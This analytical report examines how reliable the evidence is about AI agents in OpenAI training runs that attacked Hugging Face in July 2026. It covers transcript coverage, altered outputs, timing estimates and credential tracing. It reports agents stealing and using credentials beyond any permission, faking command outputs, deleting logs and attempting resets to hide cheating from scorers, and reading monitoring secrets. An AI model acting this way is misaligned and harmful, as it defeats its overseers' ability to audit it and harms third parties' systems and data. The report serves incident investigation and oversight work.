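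OpenAI then repeated the test on a larger scale. It drew 2,000 messages at random, kept about 300 that were very clearly about attacking Hugging Face, and traced 25% of them to transcripts in the early set. The reviewers think the true share was slightly higher because this search also missed some matches, and they describe the result as indicating roughly 30%. OpenAI had thus confirmed that its selection left out most of the attack. It sent this result to the reviewers on 12 August, along with the invitation to return and examine a fuller set.

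The reviewers did far better with the final set of about 1,300 transcripts. An AI model searched them, with instructions to try other methods if its first attempt failed. It found the exact action that wrote 93 of the 100 messages. The reviewers believe it found the right agent but not the action for about six more, which leaves one message with no known author.

Some of the near misses show how activity can disappear from a transcript. In three cases, the agent's transcript stopped between half an hour and three and a half hours before the message appeared on the board, so the end of the run was probably missing. Two other messages came from one agent that had lost part of its transcript when its computing environment was reset. In its reasoning, that agent discussed seeing messages on the board that it had written but did not remember sending.

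The rows in the report's table of these results add up to 101 rather than 100. The table may count one message twice, because one of the three messages that appeared after a transcript had stopped came from a program an agent had left running, and the table has a separate row for a message sent by a program. The figures in the text, 93 and six, are better to use because they leave one message unexplained.

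### How precise the test is

A sample of 100 can differ from the whole board by chance. Wijk and colleagues don't report margins of error, but readers can calculate them from the counts.

Suppose the transcripts contain the author's action for a share *p* of all the messages. The number the reviewers can trace in a random sample of 100 follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in 100 tosses of a weighted coin. An exact 95% interval contains the values of *p* reasonably compatible with the result. If *p* were at the interval's lower limit, the reviewers would have a 2.5% chance of tracing at least as many messages as they did, and if it were at the upper limit, a 2.5% chance of tracing that many or fewer.

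For 99 successes out of 100, the lower limit is the success probability *p* at which the chance of at least 99 successes is 2.5%. That chance is 100*p*⁹⁹(1 − *p*) + *p*¹⁰⁰, so the limit is about 0.946. The same method gives the other limits in the table.

| Test | Messages traced | Share | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early set, reviewers' search | 3 of 15 | 20% | 4 to 48% |
| Early set, OpenAI's search for the same messages | 6 of 15 | 40% | 16 to 68% |
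| Early set, OpenAI's larger sample | about 75 of 300 | 25% | 20 to 30% |
| Final set, exact action found | 93 of 100 | 93% | 86 to 97% |
| Final set, agent found | 99 of 100 | 99% | 94.6 to nearly 100% |

With only 15 messages, the reviewers could not tell whether they had a twentieth of the messages about the attack or nearly half. They were right to warn that they probably had a minority, but OpenAI's larger sample gave much stronger evidence of this. The improvement between the early and final sets is far too large to be due to sampling chance, even though the early tests covered only messages about the attack and the final test covered messages of every kind.

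Based on the final test, the reviewers believe they have records of "a bit over 90%" of the agents' activity on the board, and that the agents in their dataset were responsible for "well over 95%" of that activity. The second figure is higher because an agent can be in the dataset even if its transcript has gaps.

The reviewers found the exact action for 93 of 100 messages, which fairly supports the first claim, though the true share could be as low as 86%. Their separate estimate that resets wiped 3 to 4% of activity also gives the claim some support. The resets, along with some transcripts being cut short, could plausibly account for the other seven messages.

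The second claim is a little stronger than the sample justifies. The lower limit of 94.6% is just below 95%, so "probably over 95%" would have been safer than "well over". The count of 99 also depends on judgement, since the reviewers describe most of the near misses as messages that an agent "likely" wrote. Counting only the 93 exact matches and the two clear cases from the agent with the wiped transcript gives 95, with an interval of about 89 to 98%. That seems too strict, because agents usually put their names in their messages, but even then the reviewers would have the great majority of the activity.

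A larger sample would have removed most of this uncertainty. If the reviewers had traced 990 messages out of 1,000, the lower limit would have been about 98%. OpenAI had already drawn 2,000 messages for its own replication, so a larger sample was feasible in principle. But the reviewers had only two days on the third visit, and they had to search every transcript for each message.

### What the test cannot reach

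The percentages describe messages rather than agents. An agent that posted hundreds of messages was far more likely to appear in the sample than one that posted two. If 100 agents had each posted two messages and all their transcripts were missing, their 200 messages would make up about 0.3% of the total, and a random sample of 100 messages would contain none of them almost three times out of four. An agent that read the board without posting could not appear in the sample, although the search rule should have picked up its transcript.

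The missing activity is also unlikely to be spread evenly. When a transcript stops early, the reviewers lose the end of the run, when an agent would submit its answer. They think these missing endings are one reason their searches found so few submissions, and they did not carefully investigate which cheating methods agents used at that point. A dataset can therefore contain over 90% of all the activity but much less of one important part of it.

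The test left out file transfers, even though pieces of files make up most of the entries on the board. No comparable test shows whether the transcripts include the agents that sent files, though many of them presumably sent messages too. Agents used files to pass on tools, notes and results, so a single file could matter more than many messages. The reviewers decoded 4,489 of the 5,855 files and found the other 1,366 incomplete or damaged. They opened or ran only a small proportion of the decoded files.

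Within the package repository, agents also communicated through at least one other storage area, through the descriptive fields attached to stored items, and through requests for web pages with invented names. OpenAI estimates that the main board carried at least 95% of the unsanctioned communication through the repository. Wijk and colleagues consider this consistent with what they saw, but did not investigate it carefully. They discovered the use of descriptive fields while searching for deleted messages, after a search specifically for other channels had missed it. Agents also exchanged files through an outside service and through datasets on Hugging Face. The reviewers believe that all these channels carried a small minority of the communication, but they could not draw a random sample because they had no full record of the channels.

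The test also doesn't cover messages from before July. The reviewers saw only one transcript from before OpenAI replaced the repository on 6 July, that of the first agent believed to have gained administrator access. For the period between 26 June and 6 July, they accepted without checking OpenAI's attestation that they were not missing any critical steps. OpenAI also attested that the replacement had erased the earlier messages from the repository. But in its technical report, OpenAI writes that it preserved the old repository's storage when it took the system offline on 5 July, and it quotes a note that an agent left there on 12 May. At least some of the earlier messages therefore seem to survive, and later reviewers with a wider scope could ask for them.

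The most serious gap concerns agents that never used the board. The search rule selected only agents whose transcripts mentioned it, so it would have missed an agent that reached Hugging Face on its own and never mentioned the board. Judging from the totals, roughly 100 of the 285 early transcripts did not match the new rule, even though OpenAI had picked them for signs of intrusion. Some may have fallen outside the dates or come from other tests, but they are a reason not to treat the board's users as a complete list of the agents involved.

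OpenAI supplied both the board and the transcripts. Because these are separate records, comparing them could expose an incomplete selection of transcripts, as it did in August. It would not reveal whether the company had removed both an agent's transcript and its messages from the board. There is no sign that OpenAI did this, and its willingness to confirm the early shortfall counts in its favour.

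A record held by someone else would provide a stronger check. One commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* argued that investigators need raw data from every system the agents could reach, including other companies' systems where necessary. Reviewers could take a random sample of the roughly 17,600 actions that Hugging Face's responders recovered and look for each one in the transcripts. This would measure how much of the attack the transcripts cover, and it could reveal an agent that had never posted a message.

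## Checking whether the records can be trusted

The reviewers had recovered records of most of the agents' activity on the message board, but those records could still be inaccurate. Investigators usually trust a log because the intruder could not have changed it. Here, some agents had taken control of parts of the machines they ran on, including parts that fed information into their own transcripts.

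### Altered transcripts

The model writes the reasoning and commands in a transcript, while the sandbox runs the commands and returns the outputs. An agent that controls part of the sandbox can interfere with those outputs, so a transcript alone can't prove that a command did what it appears to have done. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had altered outputs in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total.

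The reviewers think these alterations did little harm to the evidence. Every one they found was a small test and easy to spot. They looked for subtler alterations, and for agents that had changed many outputs to achieve some further aim, and found neither. To alter outputs, an agent also had to make preparations that appear in its transcript, and it could receive only output that the transcript contains. The transcripts are therefore still a good record of what each agent saw and thought, even where they don't accurately show what a machine did. Hugging Face's logs separately record what happened on its servers during the attack.

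The reviewers acknowledge that they could have missed better-hidden alterations, since an agent that fully succeeded might leave no sign in the transcript. They doubt this happened, because the tests they saw were far from tampering that erases its own traces. If agents had got that far, the reviewers would expect to find some moderately sophisticated attempts too. They also saw no messages on the board announcing such a success, though they did not search thoroughly.

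This argument is reasonable, but it assumes that the reviewers' searches would have found the middling attempts, and those searches had a mixed record. An early search for deception missed the altered outputs. The reviewers found them only on the third visit, while following up that search, and then searched specifically for tampering. That search also missed several cases, including one by PHASEONE10841, the agent that started the main board. The agents were also improving quickly, and their methods on 11 July were much more powerful than two days earlier.

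OpenAI's technical report says that no attempt the company observed to manipulate these records affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see. That is hard to reconcile with the 96 transcripts, because Wijk and colleagues write that agents altered outputs in the actual transcripts OpenAI gave them. The two statements may concern different things, since OpenAI's appears in a discussion of how the models behaved in training. OpenAI may also mean that its logs faithfully recorded whatever the sandbox returned, even when that was false. The reviewers did not see OpenAI's report before publication, so they had no chance to ask about the discrepancy.

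Some agents also wanted to remove earlier entries from their transcripts, mainly to hide cheating from the scorer. They often edited or deleted logs they could reach from inside the sandbox, but this did not affect the transcripts, which OpenAI recorded by a different mechanism. The reviewers found no successful deletion up to 13 July. They could not rule one out after that date, because agents later gained much wider access to OpenAI's systems before the company extracted the transcripts for review.

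The company could also have removed material itself. OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and the reviewers noticed nothing to suggest otherwise.

### Resets and missing endings

Most of the transcripts are missing a little activity, which need not mean that anyone tampered with them. Environment resets erased an estimated 3 to 4% of the activity of agents on the board. But the resets came in three waves, one late on 9 July and two larger ones between late on 10 July and early on 11 July, around the time the attack on Hugging Face's production systems began.

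A reset wiped the latest part of the agent's memory as well as its transcript, but its messages stayed on the board. The agent then continued without knowing what it had just done, so its later reasoning may not show that anything is missing.

The reviewers saw weak circumstantial evidence that agents' experiments with altering outputs had caused some of the resets. If so, gaps are more common in the transcripts where they matter most, those of agents that were tampering with their records. Some agents also tried to trigger resets deliberately to erase evidence. The reviewers saw no sign that any agent succeeded, but a successful reset would have erased the record of the attempt. Their confidence that none succeeded comes mainly from the board, where agents had tried hard to cause and predict resets and had repeatedly failed.

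Readers can't examine this loss in much detail. OpenAI redacted how often resets occurred and how the reviewers estimated their length. The reviewers published a chart of when resets happened, but warn that they may have rounded its counts in a way they deliberately don't describe.

An unknown fraction of transcripts also end too early, which makes it hard to tell whether an agent stopped working or just stopped being recorded. When an agent's program kept posting to the board for hours after the transcript ended, the reviewers think the agent was probably still working, but the program may have kept running after the agent stopped.

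The same doubt applies to the sudden stop at about 01:30 on 12 July. The reviewers suspected that an outside process had killed the runs, but they did not examine the ends of those transcripts to confirm it. Activity on the board, which is a separate record, also died down well before Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July, so most of these agents probably did stop, whatever the cause.

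### The copy of the message board

OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, a week after the end of the period under review. By then, agents had had two opportunities to change it. They gained administrator rights over the package repository on the morning of 13 July and, on 19 July, over the server cluster that ran it.

Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that agents materially altered the board. In the transcripts, agents sometimes tried to edit or delete messages, but the reviewers never saw an attempt succeed, and agents had little reason to try. This is good evidence for the days up to 13 July but much weaker evidence for 19 July, when agents had far more power over the system and the reviewers had no transcripts.

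OpenAI's table of events shows that at 17:11 on 19 July, someone or something deleted software containers and storage volumes that agents had created in OpenAI's systems, and carried out a "cleanup". This was 26 minutes before OpenAI's responders began stopping the runs. The company does not identify who was responsible, and the entry deserves more explanation. If the agents did it, they removed traces of their own work the day before OpenAI made the copy.

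OpenAI's staff were also changing the system. In the first hours of 20 July they disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. Disabling a repository doesn't necessarily change its contents, but neither report gives the hour when OpenAI copied the board, so readers can't tell whether the copy was made before or after these changes.

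The contents of the copy provide some reassurance. The reviewers matched 93 of their 100 sampled messages to the exact actions that wrote them, which they could not have done if agents had rewritten messages on a large scale. Agents had also split files into numbered pieces, often stating the total in the name. Where they did, the number of surviving pieces matched the total in the vast majority of cases, which would be unlikely if agents had deleted entries indiscriminately.

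The agents accidentally provided another check on 13 July, when some of them began to sign their messages digitally. A valid signature shows that nobody has changed a message since its author signed it. The reviewers found valid signatures on 429 messages from 19 agents. These are less than 1% of the messages on the board, but they are the only ones that include proof that they weren't changed.

None of these checks would reveal that a whole message had been deleted, because a deleted message can't appear in a sample drawn from the board and leaves no gap in a numbered series. To check for deletions, the reviewers would have had to take a random sample of successful posts from the transcripts and look for each one in the copy. They do not report doing this.

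The database that the reviewers built from the transcripts contains about 110,000 messages, but they put the contents of the board at just over 70,000 messages and files. They attribute the excess to double counting and, more importantly, to posts that failed, for example because they were too long. This is probably right, but checking a sample would have confirmed it. The database is strong evidence that agents sent the messages it contains, and weaker evidence that they sent no others.

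### Forensic safeguards

Forensic investigators routinely guard against this kind of doubt by copying a system before anyone repairs it and calculating a hash of the copy, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data. They record who has handled the copy, and analyse a duplicate so that the first copy stays untouched. Security teams can also send logs to separate storage, where an intruder who takes over a machine cannot rewrite earlier entries.

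OpenAI had some of these safeguards. It preserved the old repository's storage on 5 July. Later, it preserved files that agents had left on an outside service, then removed them from public view. It also recorded the transcripts separately from the logs that agents could reach. The reviewers worked with an extracted copy of the board rather than the live system.

However, neither report mentions a hash of the board or a record of who handled it. OpenAI also wiped and reinstalled compromised servers and began rebuilding the cluster, but does not say whether it copied them first. CrowdStrike may have kept fuller records while validating OpenAI's key findings, but OpenAI does not list those findings.

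If OpenAI had calculated a hash on 20 July, the reviewers could have confirmed that they received exactly what the company had copied, but not whether agents had changed the board the day before. To check that, they would have needed an earlier copy, or a log of changes kept somewhere the agents could not reach.

### Working out when things happened

The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each run but none for individual actions. OpenAI told the reviewers that it could not reconstruct the missing timestamps within the limits of time and computing power, so Wijk and colleagues developed their own method.

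The reviewers began by searching for moments when an agent had learned the real time, such as by checking the date on its computer or receiving a fresh response from a website. Many of these clock readings exist only because agents reached the internet when they were not supposed to. The reviewers' program checked that each reading came from the right command and discarded any that conflicted with the order of the transcript or with the run's start and end times. The reviewers sometimes added the time of an agent's first post on the board.

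For an action between two readings, they assumed that every entry in the transcript took equally long. If the clock read *t*₁ at entry *m* and *t*₂ at entry *n*, the estimated time of entry *k* is

*t*₁ + (*t*₂ − *t*₁) × (*k* − *m*) / (*n* − *m*).

Suppose an agent saw 10:00 at entry 200 and 10:30 at entry 260. Entry 220 is a third of the way between them, so the method places it at 10:10. But if the agent had spent 25 of those 30 minutes waiting for a command at entry 210, entry 220 would have come at about 10:27.

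The reviewers extended the trend from nearby readings to cover the periods before the first reading and after the last, if at least four of those nearby readings fitted a straight line well. Otherwise they used the run's approximate start or end time. They also adjusted the method for resets, but OpenAI redacted the details.

To test the method, they hid one known reading at a time, estimated it from its neighbours and compared the estimate with the real value. In about 139,000 checks, the median error was about 12 seconds. The estimate was within about a minute in 90% of cases and within five minutes in 99.8%, which leaves nearly 300 with larger errors. The worst was off by about nine hours, but the fifth worst by only about 20 minutes.

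These results make the method look better than it is, because clock readings tend to cluster. If an agent checks the time 50 times in ten minutes and then not at all for six hours, almost all the test cases will come from those ten minutes, where each hidden reading has another just seconds away. The six hours will contribute almost nothing to the test, even though the estimates there are the least reliable. The reviewers also tested only readings that had others fairly close on both sides, which excluded the beginnings and ends of transcripts. They acknowledge these weaknesses and think testing every reading they had would have been better.

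A smaller test avoided some of this bias. The reviewers chose ten clock readings and ten actions between readings, and OpenAI retrieved the exact times of all 20. The readings were accurate to within a few seconds, and the estimated times of the actions were accurate to within a few minutes. The estimates were less precise than the larger test's median error of 12 seconds, which is consistent with the larger test being too easy.

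Ten estimates are too few to rule out occasional large errors. If one estimate in ten were badly wrong, a random sample of ten would still contain no bad ones about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). If one in four were, this would happen only about 6% of the time, so frequent large errors are unlikely given the test result. The reviewers still warn that some estimated times could be wrong by hours where readings are sparse or near the ends of transcripts.

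The method is good enough for hourly activity charts but less reliable for deciding which of two agents did something first. The reviewers credit one agent with the first widely discussed demonstration of altered outputs, but at least three others appear to have managed it slightly earlier. The reviewers acknowledge that inaccurate times might explain this. Their search also flagged one alteration that seemed to predate the board. They now think this was a mistake, possibly caused by a wrong time or a transcript in the wrong order.

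The timing of the main events is more reliable. The reviewers' approximate times are within ten minutes of OpenAI's for three events: the discovery of the Hugging Face credentials, the first disclosure of data from a production server and the first command run on one. However, the reviewers relied on OpenAI's and Hugging Face's timelines for some technical details of the attack. OpenAI could evidently retrieve exact times for selected actions, so a later investigation could ask for them wherever the order of events is disputed.

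### Which claims the reviewers checked

The table sorts the main factual claims by who vouches for them. "Checked" means the reviewers tested the claim against records, most of which OpenAI supplied. "Attested" means they accepted OpenAI's word.

| Claim | Status | Basis or limits |
|---|---|---|
| About 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 joined the attack | Checked | Searches of the transcripts, with an AI model identifying the attackers |
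| The transcripts contain most of the agents' activity on the board from 7 to 13 July | Checked | Random sample of 100 messages |
| Agents altered outputs in at least 96 transcripts | Checked | A minimum, because the search missed some cases |
| About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on the internal research model | Checked | Other models may have played a small part |
| Agents lost access to Hugging Face on 13 July | Checked | Transcripts agree with Hugging Face's account |
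| The transcripts were unredacted | Attested | Reviewers noticed no sign of redaction |
| OpenAI copied the board on 20 July | Attested | The latest entries date from 19 July |
| The reviewers were missing no critical steps between 26 June and 6 July | Attested | Reviewers saw one transcript from before 6 July |
| Replacing the repository on 6 July erased the earlier messages | Attested | OpenAI also reports preserving the old storage |
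| OpenAI never intended to release the internal research model | Attested | Reviewers could not run the model |
| Agents first gained administrator access to the repository on 26 June | Not examined | Confirming the date was out of scope |
| Agents left the board unaltered on 19 July | Not examined | Reviewers had no transcripts from that day |
| No observed tampering affected the logs that OpenAI's graders and monitors see | Not examined | Hard to reconcile with the 96 altered transcripts |
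| OpenAI's production safeguards would have flagged most of the dangerous actions | Not examined | The agreement excluded safeguards |

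## Verifying which credentials and services the agents used

A transcript is good evidence of what an agent tried to do and what it thought had happened. But most of the attack took place on other companies' computers, and an investigator has to trace the credentials to establish what the agents did there. The statement "the agent used a stolen credential" can contain up to six claims, and a record that proves one of them may provide little evidence for the next.

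### From finding a credential to losing it

An agent first has to find a credential, which may not be valid. A service then accepts or refuses it. If the service accepts it, the agent gains certain rights, which can be very narrow. The agent may use them to read or change data, or it may do nothing. The access eventually ends.

| Claim | Best record | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The agent found a credential | Transcript | Whether the credential worked |
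| The credential was valid | Service owner's list of active credentials | Whether anyone used it |
| The service accepted it | Service owner's access log, supported by the laboratory's network log | Which agent sent the request |
| It gave certain rights | Service owner's permission settings at the time | Whether the agent used those rights |
| The agent read or changed data | Service owner's log of data access and changes, matched to a transcript | Where copies went |
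| Access ended | Revocation record, with refused requests after it | Whether another credential still worked |

The message board is the best evidence that an agent shared a credential, but weaker evidence that the credential worked, because the agent could be wrong about that. A laboratory's network log shows that a request left its network, but because most web traffic is encrypted, the log may show only where the request went and how much data came back.

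A service can refuse an agent that has a valid credential. Wijk and colleagues report that on 10 July Hugging Face turned some agents away as bots because they were connecting from an OpenAI server. Other agents asked for access to private datasets and got it. Those approved requests could look legitimate in an access log.

The rights that come with a credential matter just as much. One GPT-5.6 Sol agent obtained a temporary credential belonging to a Hugging Face production machine. According to OpenAI, the credential worked and let the agent read some information about that machine, but Hugging Face's systems refused the agent's requests for wider listings and stored secrets. Reporting only that the agent obtained a production credential would be accurate but would suggest far more access than it had.

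### Fourteen credentials or two

The two main accounts disagree about the discovery that made the attack possible. OpenAI writes that an agent found 14 Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset on Hugging Face, and OpenAI's table of events puts this at 09:41 on 10 July. Wijk and colleagues write that an agent called 38148c found two working credentials at around 9:40. Both accounts say the agent posted what it had found to the message board.

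These are almost certainly the same discovery, but the numbers are hard to reconcile. OpenAI's table describes all 14 credentials as valid and able to write to the site, which doesn't fit the obvious explanation that the agent found 14 and only two worked.

The agent may instead have tested or posted two credentials immediately and the rest later, or the 14 credentials may have belonged to just two accounts. The reviewers could also have made a mistake. They added this episode to their report while away from OpenAI's offices, and they say in a footnote that they therefore could not be sure which agent had asked for the search. The reasoning they quote from 38148c begins "All prefixed valid, multiple accounts, write tokens!" "All" would be an odd word for two credentials, so the quotation fits OpenAI's figure slightly better.

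Fourteen is probably the more accurate count of credentials found, because OpenAI had longer to check and could return to the full records. An outside reviewer could settle the question by counting the different credentials in that one transcript and asking Hugging Face which of them were active at the time. The answer matters because each credential's owner would need to know whether an agent had changed anything in their account.

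Neither number tells readers how many credentials the agents used. OpenAI writes that they used "some of the exposed credentials" and gives no count.

On 26 May, agents in an unrelated training run found six exposed Hugging Face user credentials and used them to send requests to create and write to repositories, which are the site's folders for data and code. OpenAI has no evidence of a connection with the July attack. It does not say whether any of the six were also among the 14, though its staff could check by comparing the two lists. If some were, working credentials had remained publicly exposed for more than six weeks after OpenAI's agents first used them.

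### From user accounts to production systems

The 14 credentials gave agents the rights of ordinary Hugging Face users. The production credentials that agents took on 11 July were much more serious, because Hugging Face's own machines used them to reach one another.

Those credentials spread quickly. According to OpenAI's table, a production server disclosed internal data at 04:38, and production credentials were on the message board 26 minutes later. By that evening, agents also had a key to Hugging Face's private code, a key to its internal network and a working token for its staff messaging platform. The next afternoon, they obtained production database credentials and dozens of keys for other companies' services.

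For several of these, the published evidence is incomplete. OpenAI reports that agents confirmed two kinds of messaging token were valid and accessed the platform, but does not say whether they read anyone's messages. Hugging Face could find out only if the platform's logs record which conversations were opened with each token.

Even less is known about the keys to other companies' services. OpenAI says that agents obtained them, but doesn't say which companies they belonged to or whether agents tried them. Wijk and colleagues paraphrase the reasoning of one agent that had credentials for a cloud computing service. The agent noted that the board had not forbidden using them outside Hugging Face, and concluded that it was free to see what they could reach. This is evidence that the agent considered going further, but it doesn't show whether the agent did. The agreement with OpenAI kept the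 reviewers from investigating attacks on other targets, so the companies that issued the keys would have to search their own logs for signs of use.

A stolen credential can also go unused for more than a day. Agents took the key to Hugging Face's internal network at 20:18 on 11 July, and OpenAI's table first shows them using it at 22:59 the next day, nearly 27 hours later. An investigator who checked only the first few hours after the theft would have concluded that the agents never used the key.

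On 19 July, agents listed and read 956 secrets from OpenAI's own store of passwords and keys, including some for the tool that monitors the company's systems for attacks. The reviewers had no transcripts from that day, so they relied on OpenAI's account for this finding.

### How far the agents got

OpenAI reports that agents ran code on 41 production workers, gained root access on at least one production node, downloaded four private code repositories and had administrator-equivalent access to one cluster. None of these figures comes from the outside review, in which Wijk and colleagues write only that by early on 12 July agents had compromised "much more" of Hugging Face's infrastructure and had reached several private database records and repositories. They took some of the technical detail from the two companies' timelines, and the extent of the compromise was outside the scope of their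 review, so their report doesn't confirm OpenAI's figures.

A worker here is a container, a self-contained package of software that processes datasets. Several can run on one physical machine, or node, so the 41 workers may have run on fewer than 41 machines. OpenAI describes compromised workers sending details of themselves to a public dataset that the agents controlled, and it raised its count as more reports came in. 41 therefore appears to be the number of workers known to have reported back, and any that ran the agents' code but failed to report may be missing from it. Hugging Face ran the workers and hosted the dataset, so it could check the number against its own logs.

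Root access means complete control of a machine. OpenAI reports root access on "at least one" node but doesn't say how many others it was able to rule out.

The evidence about code repositories is more specific, since OpenAI names the four that agents downloaded. Agents had listed many more, but seeing a repository's name doesn't mean they had its contents. On 13 July they also altered a private repository and opened a draft proposal to change its code. Nobody merged the proposal, so the change never reached the live product. But the episode was not harmless, because opening the proposal triggered an automated process that ran a small program for the agents. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* warns that even if no unauthorised package shipped, the intruder may still have been able to write to the code.

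OpenAI's description of the agents' cluster access is confusing. OpenAI says in its summary that agents had administrator-equivalent access to one connected cluster and a container with unusually wide rights in another. In the detailed account, it calls the access to the first cluster "administrator-equivalent, read-only inventory access", although a real administrator can also make changes. Elsewhere it refers to administrative and host-level access "across multiple Hugging Face clusters". Perhaps the credential carried administrator rights and the agent used them only to look around. The agent also saw a list of about 54 destinations through the same credential, but OpenAI's report does not suggest that agents entered most of them. Hugging Face's permission settings would show what the agent could have done in each cluster, and its activity logs would show what the agent did.

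The best-documented thefts are of particular files. On 12 July an agent downloaded a private 731-megabyte file from a Hugging Face user's account to a rented sandbox outside OpenAI, and that evening an agent brought the same file into OpenAI's environment. An investigator could match the download in Hugging Face's storage log with the arrival in OpenAI's network log, then compare the file's contents with the original. That would prove the theft without relying on anything an agent wrote, though it would not show whether further copies exist.

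### Hugging Face's timeline and OpenAI's

Hugging Face published its technical timeline on 27 July, a month before the other two reports. It is the closest thing in the public record to a service owner's log, though part of it is based on logs from the rented sandbox. Schneier quotes the responders as explaining that the agents had encrypted many of their programs and that an AI model, GLM-5.2, helped decipher most of them. Some of the programs presumably remain undeciphered.

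The table compares the main points in the timeline with OpenAI's account. All times are UTC.

| Point | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Start | First recovered action at 02:28 on 9 July | First code run on the rented sandbox at 08:30 on 9 July |
| Time inside Hugging Face | About two and a half days | First production data disclosed at 04:38 on 11 July |
| End | Last recovered action at 14:14 on 13 July | Last listed theft from Hugging Face at 00:54 on 13 July |
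| Intruder | "An autonomous AI agent" | Many agents working on separate tasks |
| Scale | About 17,600 actions | No total for actions, but 41 workers |

The two accounts mostly agree. The first disclosure, as timed by OpenAI, came just under 58 hours (2.4 days) before the last action Hugging Face recovered. This fits Hugging Face's description of "roughly two and a half days inside our infrastructure", quoted by skybrian in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*.

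The starting times look inconsistent because Hugging Face reports activity six hours before OpenAI reports agents running code on the sandbox. The sandbox belonged to an application that tested people's solutions to a cybersecurity benchmark, and Hugging Face's total of 17,600 actions includes both commands and submissions to that application. Agents may have begun by submitting solutions in the ordinary way. If so, some of the actions happened before the agents had broken into anything, and many took place outside Hugging Face.

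The accounts probably differ about the end of the attack because OpenAI lists only key events. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* puts the last action after Hugging Face's security team had cut network access, so that action may have been a failed attempt to get back in.

OpenAI contributed to Hugging Face's timeline, Fortune reports, so the agreement between the two companies' accounts is not independent confirmation. But Hugging Face had already described a log of more than 17,000 events on 16 July, the day before OpenAI first contacted it about the intrusion. It must have gathered most of its raw evidence without OpenAI's help, and that evidence deserves more weight than the later narrative that both companies worked on. The sandbox logs are weaker evidence because the agents had full control of the sandbox and could have changed them. An action that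 also appears in Hugging Face's server records is therefore better established than one that appears only in the sandbox logs.

Hugging Face's account changed as it learned more. In its first disclosure, the company reported access to some internal datasets and service credentials, and was still assessing whether the intruder had reached customers' data. Dubach notes that the later timeline added findings about customer content. Honest investigations tend to develop this way, which is a reason to date any statement about the intrusion's scope.

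On 16 July, Hugging Face said it had found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or applications. That statement needs rechecking because OpenAI later reported that one agent "repurposed" a public dataset to store stolen private data and another copied private rows into a public dataset. The two accounts are compatible if the agents created these datasets themselves. But if either dataset belonged to a user whose credential had leaked, the agents changed that user's public dataset. Hugging Face could determine which happened by checking when each dataset was created and which account owned it.

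### Other services caught up in the attack

The rented sandbox was an application that a Modal customer was running. Modal's chief technology officer, Akshat Bubna, told Reuters in a statement reproduced by Willison that the customer had left it open to anyone on the internet and that Modal's own platform was not compromised. OpenAI agrees that the application did not require users to authenticate.

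If that is right, the agents needed no credential, and an investigator who followed only stolen credentials would miss the base for the whole attack. But OpenAI's table lists agents using the message board at 03:32 on 9 July to share an access key for the benchmark application and instructions for breaking in. The key may have been for some other function, or agents may have shared it without needing it. The customer's access log would show whether any request used the key.

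Bubna can provide information about Modal's platform, but only his customer knows what private material was in the customer's container. OpenAI's report contains nothing from that customer. Agents had full control of the container and used it to send requests to other services, sometimes using credentials that people had already exposed.

Agents also used an account at Organization 1, OpenAI's name for a company that stores software packages. One of the company's users had leaked a credential. According to OpenAI's table, agents found it on 9 July in a public archive of text snippets and began uploading files 45 minutes later. They used the account to store programs, stolen credentials and other data until 13 July.

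OpenAI found no evidence of harm to Organization 1 beyond the use of that account. This is more reassuring about the company than about the account's owner, because a GPT-5.6 Sol agent added a label to one of the account's existing repositories. OpenAI does not name Organization 1 or report a statement from it, so outsiders can't question the company as journalists questioned Modal.

There may be other cases. OpenAI calls Organization 1 the "most notable" of a limited number, and says agents also sent requests to unnamed outside services from the Modal customer's container. A full review would list every service that received a request carrying someone else's credential, including failed requests, so that each owner could check.

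### When access ended

The strongest match between the companies' records came from the credentials OpenAI found on 20 July among the files from the Organization 1 account. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them, a detail Willison (2026) highlights in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. OpenAI doesn't say when or where agents obtained those two, so it is unclear from the published accounts whether they were among the credentials found on 10 July.

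Credentials like these are long random strings, so two companies are very unlikely to hold the same one by coincidence. In its investigation, Hugging Face had also found the address of OpenAI's package repository and the same Organization 1 account. Any one of these would have been a strong lead, and together they made another explanation unlikely even before anyone had read a transcript.

Transcripts are less reliable about when access ended, because an agent sees only that something has stopped working. Wijk and colleagues quote or paraphrase several agents on 13 July. One correctly concluded that its credential was invalid and told the board. Another received a service-unavailable error, decided that the service was probably overloaded and waited for it to recover. A third noticed that its token for a software repository had expired some time earlier. An investigator who treated all three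 as revocations would get the times wrong.

Cancelling stolen credentials may not end an intruder's access. One agent downloaded the 731-megabyte file with a token that agents had made themselves, using signing material taken from Hugging Face. A service uses signing material to mark its tokens as genuine. As long as the service trusts that material, an intruder who has it can make new tokens that appear on no list of issued credentials. OpenAI had this problem on 19 July, when agents regained control of the package repository. To show that access has ended, an owner needs a record that it also replaced the signing material, and later log entries showing that the service rejected tokens made with the old material.

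### Tracing an action to one agent

Hugging Face understandably described a single autonomous agent. Hundreds of agents shared the same stolen credentials and often the same outside machine, so to Hugging Face their requests would have looked like one intruder's. The access log would show the user or server that owned the credential, and the network address would lead back to the sandbox.

OpenAI's records can distinguish one agent from another. For example, a GPT-5.6 Sol agent took a Hugging Face production credential from the message board and used it to read ten rows of a protected dataset. Hugging Face's log could show that someone used the credential to read those rows, but only a transcript could show that a different agent had stolen it, or which model the agent reading the rows ran on. Hugging Face must have relied on information from OpenAI when it later referred to "a combination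 of OpenAI models".

Stolen data in an agent's transcript is poor evidence that the agent broke in to get it. On 11 July, one agent opened four files containing data from Hugging Face's production servers. OpenAI found that other agents had already put the files in a public dataset and that this agent had never touched the servers.

To match an entry in Hugging Face's log to a transcript, an investigator would have to compare something distinctive, such as a file name or the exact text of a command, as well as the times. The 17,600 recovered actions span about 108 hours, an average of roughly 163 an hour, and the reviewers' estimated times were usually within a few minutes of the truth. If an estimate could be off by three minutes in either direction, the six-minute window would contain about 16 actions on average, and many more on the busiest day.

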